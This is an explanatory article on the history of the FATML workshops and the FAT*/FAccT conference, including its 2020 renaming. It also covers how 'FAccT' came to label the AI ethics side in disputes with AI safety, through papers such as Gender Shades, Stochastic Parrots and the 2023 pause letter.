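# From FATML to FAccT: a conference name and its use as a label in disputes between AI ethics and AI safety

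## The FATML workshops and the first FAT* conference, 2014 to 2018

The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT, is a yearly academic conference on how automated decision systems affect people. It grew out of FATML, a workshop series that began in 2014, and was called FAT* (said "fat star") until 2020. Writers on artificial intelligence also use "FAccT" for the people on the "AI ethics" side of disputes with "AI safety", and for the views they supposedly hold. AI ethics here means work on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety means work on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including loss of human control.

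### The first workshop

On 12 December 2014, Solon Barocas of Princeton University and Moritz Hardt of IBM Research ran a one-day workshop in Montreal called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program works out its own rules from examples.) The workshop was one of 37 at that year's NIPS, now NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

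Barocas and Hardt, the organisers, began their abstract for the NeurIPS workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* with "growing anxieties" about machine learning's role in hiring, health care, education, policing and commerce. They drew on a White House report from a 90-day review of big data that President Obama had requested at the start of 2014. The reviewers warned that decisions based on such data could discriminate unintentionally, and called for more technical expertise to prevent this. "Our workshop takes up this call", Barocas and Hardt wrote.

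Neither organiser seems to have published an account of why they chose the words "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency", but the two versions of their abstract give a hint. The version in the NIPS (2014) workshop book begins by proposing a workshop "on fairness in machine learning", and the other two nouns appear only later. The online version has all three in its first sentence and adds the White House reviewers' alarm about an "opaque decision-making environment". Fairness may well have come first, with transparency as the answer to the worry about opacity. Accountability is harder to trace, because the closest either version comes to the idea is a question about practical ways to test whether a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) complies with a policy.

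The talks make the words more concrete. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel, wrote up the day on her blog, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). (Cancelled flights cost her the first two talks.)

Sorelle Friedler spoke about fairness, presenting joint work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. A program that sorts résumés will probably repeat the discrimination in past hiring if it has access to applicants' race. Deleting race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because zip code correlates with race closely enough for the program to pick up the old pattern again. The three researchers defined precisely when such information has been removed. They also proposed a repair: rank people within their own group and let the program use only that rank. O'Neil illustrated this with a mathematics department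 that wants 40% of its graduate students to be women. The department ranks men and women separately and takes the top of each list, so that of ten places, four go to the best-ranked women and six to the best-ranked men. She pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, and she favoured it because, in her view, women's scores understate their ability. Someone who thinks the original scores are accurate will see the repair as a distortion, and mathematics can't settle which view is right.

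Ed Felten and Josh Kroll spoke about accountability and suggested an encrypted trail of records that would let an agency prove it had used a given algorithm faithfully, and the same one for everybody. O'Neil gave the hypothetical example of a program that sets punishments for drug use, where the records would show whether the authorities had applied different rules to different people. Lawyers call this procedural fairness. It is a much weaker standard than fairness in Friedler's sense, because a biased rule would meet it as long as the agency applied the rule identically to everyone.

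On transparency, Michael Tschantz reported on experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They started browsers with no cookies (the small files by which websites recognise a returning visitor), treated each browser as an imaginary person, and recorded which advertisements it received and what Google's advertising profile of that person contained. When the imaginary people differed only in sex, the "men" got far more advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000. These were mostly for coaching services, so the advertisers may have decided that men are more likely to pay for coaching, but Tschantz and Datta couldn't tell from the outside whose choice it was. They also found that users could not see or correct their marital status in the profile, although advertisers could target them by it. Participants discussed whether such findings are stable, since Google constantly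 changes its system and the same experiment might give a different result an hour later.

On the closing panel, Foster Provost addressed another kind of transparency with a method for explaining the output of a complicated model. His example was a model that predicts whether people are gay from their Facebook "likes", and the method lists the likes that counted most. This problem differs from the one with Google's profile page, because Google could have shown users their marital status whenever it wanted to, while the builders of a very complex model may not understand its predictions themselves.

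### From workshop series to conference

The workshop became a yearly event. The second was in Lille in July 2015, the third in New York in November 2016 and the fourth in Halifax, Canada, in August 2017, going by the publication list on a German research group's web page, MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. The organisers scheduled the fifth for 14 and 15 July 2018 in Stockholm, alongside ICML, another large machine learning conference.

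The list of open questions had grown by the time FAT/ML's organisers issued their call for papers for Stockholm. They asked whether one can prove how an algorithm behaves without revealing it, and so have accountability without transparency. Felten and Kroll had pursued roughly the same goal in 2014. Under fairness, the organisers asked who should decide what is fair when a machine optimises for fairness, and whether there are dangers in making fairness a computational problem at all. With the last question, the organisers themselves raised a standard criticism of this kind of research.

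Researchers in other areas of computing had meanwhile started their own workshops. These included FAT/Rec for recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), DAT for data and algorithmic transparency, Ethics in NLP for natural language processing, and a *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web*, planned for Perth in April 2017. The new conference was meant to bring these efforts together, which is why its name had an asterisk. Sebastian Benthall, a research scientist at New York University, explained in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ that the asterisk is a wildcard, a character that stands for any other text in a computer search. Taken literally, "FAT*" matches FAT/ML and FAT/Rec but not DAT or Ethics in NLP, the other two names on his list.

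The first FAT* conference met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release three weeks earlier, still on ACM FAccT's website, the organisers announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials and said they expected over 450 people. Barocas was general chair, and several others from Montreal also returned. PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) lists Datta and Tschantz on a paper about discrimination in online advertising, and Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian on one about predictive policing.

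In FAT*'s first call for papers, the programme chairs invited submissions from computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and scholars in the humanities. They listed topics such as mathematical definitions of fairness, audits of algorithms, explanations of their outputs and the privacy of user data. The list, which the chairs said was not complete, included nothing about highly capable AI escaping human control. FATML's two founders, Barocas and Hardt, explicitly left AI safety out of the textbook on fairness they wrote with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, which came out of courses the three taught in 2017. They named it, along with job losses from automation, among the ethical concerns the book does not cover. They therefore separated AI safety from their own subject but still treated it as part of ethics, with no sign of a dispute.

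The organisers gave two prizes for best paper. One went to Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson for a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier has to give up in order to be fair. The other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues for a case study of a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use risk predictions when screening calls. The conference wanted both kinds of work, though they are hard to reconcile. Benthall described a "mathematization of ethics" at the conference and thought it had stalled, because researchers had by then counted 21 definitions of fairness and proved that some of them conflict. If people in one group reoffend more often than people in another, a test whose "high risk" label is equally reliable in both groups cannot also have the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate in both, unless it makes no mistakes.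 Somebody has to choose which definition to satisfy, and Benthall considered that choice political.

The field had nevertheless grown considerably in three years. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) wrote that fairness and transparency had gone from a niche with a few papers a year to a major subfield, and they cited the new conference as a sign of this growth. They also thought that the basic questions were still poorly understood.

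### *Gender Shades*

One of the 17 papers, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), measured how well three commercial products told men from women in photographs. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher who had spoken in Montreal in 2014, had already pointed out in Microsoft Research's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* that a large data set may contain smaller ones for which the average pattern doesn't hold. *Gender Shades* showed how much results for a smaller group can differ from the average.

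Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, whose parent company made one of the three products. They first examined two collections of photographs that researchers were using to test face analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could do well on either while failing badly on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The portraits were public, these parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the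 last three as darker. They used two categories for sex because the products did, and called this a reductionist view of gender.

They then ran the portraits through the products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, in April and May 2017. These are the shares of faces that each one got wrong:

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
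|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's product got about one in five darker-skinned women wrong, although its overall error rate was only 6.3%. For Face++, skin colour made practically no difference among men, but among women the error rate rose from 6.0% for lighter faces to 34.5% for darker ones. Comparing all men with all women, or all darker with all lighter faces, would not have shown this, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru examined the four groups separately.

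Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the South African portraits alone, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, and poor photographs might have explained the errors. The South African portraits were good and had the most varied skin types, and the pattern held. Microsoft's product got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on anybody else. The percentages imply only about 27 lighter-skinned women in this subset, so the perfect score on them is weak evidence, but there were over 150 darker-skinned women, and all three products got between 23% and 36% of them wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, since skin colour might be a proxy for face shape, or for ways of presenting as a man or a woman that were rare in the companies' training data.

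They also defined two of the conference's three words for this kind of technology. Transparency meant publishing who is in the training and test data. Accountability meant reporting results for each group and working to close the gaps. Felten and Kroll's records could have shown that Microsoft ran the same program on every face, but not that it worked worse on some of them. Researchers in this field were therefore using the same words with somewhat different meanings.

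According to Benthall, the speakers told the audience with some pride that companies had responded to the study by making their products more accurate. Some listeners saw this as a victory for fairness and accountability. Others could not celebrate it, because more accurate face analysis also improves surveillance, and the people whose faces the software now analyzes correctly may be those the police watch most. Benthall's blog post is one attendee's account and gives no names or numbers, so it is unclear how many people held each view.

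The objection depends on the gaps carrying over from guessing a person's sex, which the three products did, to recognising who the person is. Buolamwini and Gebru left that question to later research. But they raised policing themselves, citing an investigation that reported at least 117 million Americans were in police face recognition networks. They also wrote that accountability should include consent and redress, though they did not pursue either.

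Other people close to the conference came to a similar view. Barocas and colleagues wrote that reducing racial gaps in face recognition accuracy was valuable but "no substitute" for debating whether to use the technology in public spaces at all. In an interview about a year after the conference, TWIML AI's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach cited the study as a great example of a product that serves some groups worse than others. She also said that the right answer is sometimes not to build the product.

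Benthall went further, arguing that the conference was full of well-meaning people looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He also noted that few of the papers directly criticised large technology companies, although *Gender Shades* did test their products by name. Michael Veale had suggested adding an R to the conference's name for reflexivity, meaning that researchers should examine their own assumptions and position. Benthall wanted to add a J for justice. The name the conference took two years later included neither letter.

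## The change of name from FAT* to FAccT

The organisers announced at their second conference, in Atlanta in January 2019, that FAT* would get a new name. They chose the name about a year later and held the first conference under it more than a year after that, so sources give different dates for the change.

### When the name changed

In June 2019 Maya Ganesh, who sat on one of the next conference's selection committees, told a mailing list of internet researchers that the conference would have a "(soon to be announced) new name" (Ganesh, 2019, _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_). In the call for papers that summer, ACM FAT* (2019) promised the change for "this year", but it came slightly later.

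The steering committee ratified the conference's by-laws on 8 January 2020. According to the document history in ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020), the name changed from FAT* to FAccT on 25 January, the date also given on the conference's strategic plan. The Barcelona conference opened two days later, still named ACM FAT*. On its website, however, ACM FAccT says the name changed "immediately following the 2020 conference", which ended on 30 January.

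The two dates are probably compatible. The committees may have adopted the name on the 25th and waited until Barcelona was over to use it in public, because the programme and the proceedings already had the old one. That is an inference, since neither record explains the gap. It is also unclear who made the decision. Any amendment to the by-laws needs a vote of the steering committee, and the history mentions such votes for 2022 and 2023 but not for the new name. (It doesn't mention one for an amendment in 2021 either, so the omission may mean little.)

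People picked up the new name quickly. Shin (2020) already mentioned it on 1 March in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*. In August 2020 the organisers invited papers for "FAccT (formerly known as ACM FAT*)" (ACM FAccT, *CFP*), and the first conference under the new name met online from 3 to 10 March 2021. The change can therefore be dated to 2020, when it was decided, or to 2021, when the first conference under the new name took place.

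Other dates are wrong, usually because somebody has applied a later name to an earlier event. ServiceNow's *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), 2020* uses the later name for the Barcelona conference. The organisers have also put the new name into two of their own older documents, so neither is evidence that the name existed in 2019. The steering committee ratified the strategic plan in January 2019, but the current version has "FAccT" throughout because the organisers replaced the old name a year later. The online call for papers for Barcelona gives the conference's Twitter account as @facctconference, but Ganesh gave it as @fatconference in June 2019, so somebody must have updated the page since.

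The old name is also still used in some places. The page *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)* in dblp, a large index of computer science publications, lists the conferences up to 2020 as FAT* and the later ones as FAccT, and its web address still contains "fat". Under the by-laws, which the steering committee last amended in October 2023, organisers are still to put each year's web pages at fatconference.org.

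### The official reason

According to the ACM FAccT FAQ, the conference changed its name "to support greater inclusion". The organisers chose the new name after a year-long process with community input and an "extensive auditing phase". About a year also passed between the announcement in Atlanta and the conference in Barcelona.

The FAQ does not explain whom the old name excluded. An obvious guess is that the problem was the word "fat", a common insult about people's bodies, but no organiser seems to have published a statement confirming this. It is also unclear which names were rejected, and the FAQ only refers readers to the conference's Twitter feed for more information. "Auditing" in this field means testing a system for harmful results, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face analysis. The organisers may have tested candidate names for unwanted meanings in a similar way, though this too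 is a guess.

The stated reason fits what the organisers were doing at the time. On 31 January 2019, the last day of the Atlanta conference, the steering committee ratified a strategic plan with eight goals, one of which was to lead on diversity and inclusion. The plan (ACM FAccT, 2019) listed kinds of diversity including ethnicity, gender, sexuality, disability, income, country and academic discipline. The list, which the organisers described as incomplete, did not include body size.

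### The precedent of NeurIPS

NIPS, the much larger conference where the first FATML workshop met in 2014, had just gone through a public renaming after using its abbreviation for about 30 years. "Nips" is slang for nipples and a slur against Japanese people. Synced (2018) reported that in March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University asked the organisers to change the name because it invited sexual puns and contributed to a hostile environment.

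*What's in a name?* (Witten, Fertig and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of problems with the acronym NIPS. Participants at the 2017 conference wore lewd T-shirts about it, and a pre-conference event was called TITS. Anyone who typed nips.com instead of nips.cc landed on a pornography site, and some students said their faculty advisers had sent them the link.

The board surveyed people who had attended in the previous five years. According to Packt Hub, about 30% of the 2,270 who answered supported a change (28% of men and 44% of women). In October 2018 the board announced that the survey had produced neither a clear consensus nor a well-regarded alternative, and kept the name.

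Witten and colleagues objected to the board's use of the survey for two reasons. The first was that it reached only people who had attended, so it missed anyone whom the name or the culture around it had kept away. Surveying more attendees would not have fixed this serious flaw. They also objected to the board's comparison of the 130 women who wanted a change with the 117 who opposed one, because it gave a person who felt marginalised by the name the same weight as a person who preferred to keep it. How much more weight the first person should get is a moral question that the board couldn't settle with a survey.

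The board gave in within a month, after nearly 2,000 people signed a petition and a startup withdrew its sponsorship. The Next Web reported that the board adopted the name "NeurIPS" on 16 November. Some members had already started using it on their own.

Some objections to renaming came from people who thought the conference did have a problem with sexism. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a doctoral student at Harvard, told The Register (2018) that a code of conduct, childcare and travel scholarships would make more of a difference than a new name. Witten and colleagues replied that the board could do both, and it did. NeurIPS lists the new acronym alongside a code of conduct and support for childcare. Other researchers feared that people would not recognise a top conference under a different name. One woman who answered the survey found the proposal offensive. In a comment quoted in Quartz's *So you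 think being called NIPS SUX?*, she wrote that a change over an adolescent joke would show that the board saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second".

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related argument in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS* in December 2019, a month before FAT* changed its name. He wrote that a conference should condemn people who make demeaning puns and not let them take over an innocent word, and that renaming NIPS treated women as delicate. The mathematician Gil Kalai replied in the comments that women's views on what insults women should count for more. Kalai's point is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter, because the women in the survey were divided. Both sides also reported intimidation. Witten and colleagues described threats against women who had publicly supported the change, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published Pinker's text on his blog, said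 researchers had told him that voicing opposition could end their careers.

FAT* changed its name more easily than NeurIPS had. The organisers announced the change before they presented a new name, so the community's input was probably more about what the name should be than whether to change it. The conference was also only in its second year and had less of a reputation to lose. Like NeurIPS, it kept its full name and changed only the abbreviation, adding two more letters from "Accountability".

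The announcement in Atlanta came about eleven weeks after the NeurIPS decision, and the organisers almost certainly knew about the dispute. ACM FAccT lists Kristian Lum as a member of the 2019 executive committee. Lum, a data scientist, had written publicly about jokes about sexual assault at the closing party of NIPS in 2017. The NeurIPS case may well have influenced the organisers, but none of their documents on the renaming mentions it.

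### What else changed

The ACM has been the conference's affiliate and publisher since January 2019, a year before the conference became FAccT, so only the Atlanta and Barcelona conferences had the name "ACM FAT*". *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) also dates the affiliation loosely, saying that the workshops became "a standalone ACM conference in 2018". The proceedings moved from a machine learning series to the ACM's digital library, which covers all of computing. The organisers need the ACM's approval for their budget, but they choose their own chairs, and the strategic plan commits them to keeping the conference independent.

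The mix of disciplines changed more visibly. ACM FAT*'s *CFP* (2018) for Atlanta had one track for law, policy and critical work from the humanities, and seven others that were mostly technical. The Barcelona conference had five tracks: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice and experience, and education. Veale (2019) wrote that August, in _ACM FAT* 2020_, that the organisers had received almost 300 papers. Specialists in a paper's own track reviewed it first, and if they liked it, someone from a different track reviewed it too, so a mathematical paper on fairness might also have to convince a lawyer or a sociologist.

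In her notice to the mailing list, Ganesh wrote that FAT* had been mainly a conference for computer science and law. She said the social sciences and humanities track was a response to scholars who argued that fairness in these systems needs more than a "computational tweak". Benthall had made a similar complaint about the first conference. On the Barcelona conference's home page, however, ACM FAT* still described the programme as "centered on computer science", with strong contributions from other disciplines.

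They also set aside time for criticism of the field itself through CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency). Its organisers took the idea from a 2018 NeurIPS workshop called Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning. The call for proposals, which appears in AlgorithmWatch's *CRAFT* (2019), was open to journalists, activists, artists and public officials as well as academics. They could propose debates, exhibitions or site visits, and the co-chairs asked them to address the field's blind spots. One suggested question was how computer scientists could help draw red lines for machine learning systems.

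Hongsup Shin, who had attended every conference since 2018, went to a CRAFT session in Barcelona called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy". The panel discussed when researchers and engineers should refuse to work on a system. Campaigners were then calling for moratoria on face recognition, and some of the audience for *Gender Shades* had raised a similar worry two years earlier. Shin liked CRAFT sessions because the ordinary talks were limited to eight minutes and left little room for exchange between disciplines. He also suggested inviting more people from the companies that researchers often criticise, so that they could answer for their work and explain their difficulties.

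CRAFT began when the conference was still called FAT* and continued after the name changed. At the 2025 conference in Athens, Dudy and colleagues used a CRAFT session to start a consultation on the conference's future. Six participants wrote 33 statements by completing phrases such as "FAccT is not…" and "FAccT should…". Over the next five weeks, 128 people voted online on these statements and on others that voters added. Dudy and colleagues then drafted a report for the conference's leadership.

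The strategic plan also limited what the conference would accept. The conference's core topic was research on the social and technical problems of "computational decision-making systems". The organisers wanted a very broad range of problems, as long as they were "realistic over the near-term", and ruled out work on "purely hypothetical" ones. The plan doesn't mention AI safety, but in 2019 this rule could easily have excluded a paper on how some future AI might escape human control, though not one on safety failures in an existing system. The organisers could change these limits as the field changed, provided they did so openly and with great care.

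### R, J and E

In 2018, Veale and Benthall proposed the letters R, for reflexivity, and J, for justice, to commit the conference to something it lacked. The proposals had little to do with whether "FAT" was offensive. Both predate the announcement in Atlanta, and it is unclear whether the organisers ever considered them for the new name.

The programme did include the ideas behind the letters. One of CRAFT's four themes was how to turn the "FAT* process inwards on our own community", which is close to what Veale meant by reflexivity. The organisers referred to a worldwide reckoning with racism in their call for the 2021 conference and asked how algorithmic systems develop in relation to it. They also asked how fields such as postcolonial and disability studies could advance social justice in the design of computer systems.

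FATE adds an E, usually for ethics, and refers to the research area or to a company's research team, never to the conference. The term was in use by the time of the Barcelona conference, where a tutorial titled "Leap of FATE" proposed human rights as a framework for AI policy. Shin, summarising a paper about teaching in the area, explained FATE as "FAT + ethics". It is hard to establish who added the letter first, and people have not always agreed on what it stands for. The German research group whose web page lists the early FATML workshops uses it for explainability.

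## How the name came to stand for one side

In writing about AI, "FAccT" can mean the conference, the research area, the people who attend, or a set of views they supposedly share. Writers easily switch between these meanings, although the views are much less closely tied to the conference than the research is. Someone can present a paper there on biased hiring software without having an opinion on whether an AI could escape human control.

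Texts from 2023 use the name in all four senses. It means people in a statement from that June, which more than 250 people have signed as members of "the FAccT community". It means the research area in *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's report on an autumn workshop at Stanford University that brought AI safety researchers together with FATE researchers. By December the name was also a label for opinions. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists "FAccT" and "FATE" among the terms for one side of a conflict. The same text also uses "FAccT" for the conference itself, where people had held informal sessions to get the two sides talking.

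### The two stereotypes

The paper's authors later revised it as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). They describe two caricatures, which they call "Ethics" and "Alignment", in order to take them apart. "FAccT", "FATE", "AI ethics" and "near term" are names for Ethics, while "AI safety" and "long term" are names for Alignment. These are the views that go with each:

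| | "Ethics" | "Alignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Social harms such as bias, inequality and mistreatment of workers | Human extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
| Root of the problem | Social: technology reflects and amplifies prejudice and inequality | Technical: human goals are very hard to specify in code |
| Recent excitement about AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers | Have a lot of control over AI's effects and should answer for them | Have some control, but geopolitics and competition partly decide the outcome |
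| Effective altruism and longtermism | Rejects both | Draws its motivation from both |

Effective altruism is a movement and a strand of moral philosophy about doing the most good with the resources available. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today.

Bristow and colleagues say only that people "sometimes" use FAccT and FATE this way. They don't quote anyone doing it, and they withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so it is hard to tell how common the usage was.

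They consider both descriptions false. Discrimination, supposedly a near-term problem, will persist for the foreseeable future, and loss of control, supposedly a long-term one, may cause serious harm within a decade. People also disagree about many other questions, such as whether open-source models are dangerous and whether AI companies have too much power, and their answers don't divide neatly into two groups. The political left and right are each split on whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. The ethics and safety sides support many of the same policies, and both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously.

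Bristow and colleagues accept that the two sides also have real differences, and the main one is arguably about probability. People on the Alignment side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People on the Ethics side think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Much of the argument about urgency and money follows from this disagreement, but some would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds, because the Alignment side mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the Ethics side gives priority to those who are worst off now.

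They introduce Ethics and Alignment as caricatures, but then use the same two names for the real communities whose differences they describe. This weakens their case, because it is often unclear whether a claim is about actual researchers or the stereotype. The conference's name shifted in much the same way, from referring to a conference to referring to a set of views.

"AI safety" has also become a name for a group of people. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, took up a suggestion by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors that AI safety is a community and not a concept. He described this community as the "existential risk" camp and contrasted it with advocates who focus on current harms. He was wary of politicians who wanted to unite the two under the label "safe AI", because he feared that activists would be left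 with audits and evaluations and no way to challenge the business of collecting people's data.

### *Stochastic Parrots* and the pause letter

The conference's most prominent link to the dispute is a paper from its 2021 meeting. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, programs that learn to predict text, had become too big. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and Switch-C, from 2021, had about 1.6 trillion.

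Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and their two colleagues began with environmental harm. They cited an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Training without such a search can use far less energy. Training BERT once took roughly as much as a flight across the United States. The harms and benefits also go to different people. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, and Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for its residents to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language.

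They also objected to the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents young people and developed countries, and models pick up the prejudices in it. It is also hard to know what a very large data set contains, so Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as one can document. Finally, they argued that language models of the time did not understand language, but that people were inclined to see meaning in the output anyway. Readers could therefore take synthetic text seriously when they shouldn't, including text that repeated racist or sexist ideas.

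The paper became famous three months before the conference. Gebru co-led AI ethics at Google until December 2020, and according to Fortune (2023) the paper contributed to the company's decision to fire her. Bender's list of press coverage, on her web page *Stochastic Parrots*, includes an MIT Technology Review article from 4 December 2020 headlined "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Many people outside the field probably first heard of the paper this way. Bristow and colleagues list such treatment among the ethics side's grievances. That side sees companies penalising people for pointing out harms and then investing in the safety side's concerns, or at least voicing support for them.

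The dispute became much more visible in 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether we should automate fulfilling jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, or let machines flood us with propaganda. Over 31,000 people have signed it.

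*Stochastic Parrots* comes first in the letter's alphabetical reference list, directly above Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard book on existential risk from AI. The letter cites both as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, although Bender and colleagues had warned about models that, in their view, understood nothing.

The paper's four authors replied on 31 March. (The fourth, Margaret Mitchell, appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell.") They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and pointed out that they had proposed some of them in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The dangers they considered pressing were the exploitation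 of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the institute where Gebru now worked, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations". It recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The first two aims are also in the conference's name, so a reader could easily have taken the reply for the position of FAccT as a whole, although it was the position of four people.

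Their objection was mainly about emphasis. The letter's signatories had also addressed present problems by calling for audits, liability when AI causes harm, and help with economic disruption. Mitchell nevertheless told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

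Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another critic whose work the letter cited, fits neither stereotype. She complained that important non-existential risks don't get "Hollywood-level attention", but the cited work, which she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall, was about how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. She argued that AI can worsen a threat such as climate change well before it reaches human-level intelligence.

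### The conference's statement

FAccT issued a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy" in June 2023, during its conference in Chicago. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, put attendance at 828 people from 35 countries. VentureBeat covered the statement alongside the pause letter and a recent statement by leading researchers and executives warning of extinction from AI. Readers could easily have taken FAccT's statement as a reply to both.

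The text is milder than that. The signatories welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights. They said their research had long anticipated harms from AI "of all levels of complexity and capability", from inaccurate algorithms that deny people health care to language models that worsen misinformation. They also said tools for a safer future already exist and urged policymakers to use them. They did not mention extinction or call concern about it a distraction. They were asking to be heard on policy, and someone who worries about extinction could sign the text without contradiction.

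The signatories include Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, but also Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Andrew Critch, who has co-written a scenario of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Alan Chan, who also signed, later co-wrote an article in *Time* arguing that AI's "doomsday risks" are no reason to stop talking about present harms. Gebru is the only one of the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors who signed, though the absence of the other three is not evidence that they disagreed.

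The five members of the conference's executive committee also signed, so the statement has some official standing. It is less clear who belongs to the "community", because the signatories included artists and illustrators as well as academics, and some may not have attended the conference. They used the name FAccT for themselves as a group, but without the opinions about existential risk that the stereotype attaches to it. People on the safety side have disagreed about whether the conference's attendees are the hostile critics they have in mind.

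### Whether there was a "schism"

In July 2023 Bender published a blog post called *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*. The title is largely right about the history, because a schism is a split within a single body and the AI ethics and AI safety communities mostly have separate origins. According to Bristow and colleagues, the ethics side grew out of research on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The safety side grew out of mid-twentieth-century problems of control, and many of its current members joined to reduce existential risk. In many cases the two had barely interacted. However, the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treats AI safety as one ethical concern among others.

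Bristow and colleagues also cite the post for two harsher claims: that concern about AI safety is rooted in eugenics, and that elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them before it harms everyone else. People on the safety side reply that such criticism lumps together distinct ideas. Even if concern about AI safety were rooted in eugenics, that would not show that the risk is small.

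The mathematician Olle Häggström examined the hostility from the other side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He started from a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had recently thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström concluded that calls for the other community to be quiet come "overwhelmingly" from ethicists, although he had expected to find them on both sides. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about work on AI ethics itself, only about ethicists who wanted them to stop talking about existential risk.

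He says his own sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and his evidence is his reading and conversations, not a count. The claim is still plausible, and both lists of grievances in Bristow and colleagues are compatible with it, because people can belittle a group's work without asking the group to stop. Ethicists complain that safety advocates have dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" or arguments about status, disregarded their expertise and gloated over media attention. Safety advocates complain that ethicists call their concerns a fetish or a pseudo-religion, and that raising these concerns in good faith has brought them social and professional punishment. Ethicists also have more reason to ask the other side to stop, because they believe they are losing money and attention, though some on the safety side dispute that there is an imbalance.

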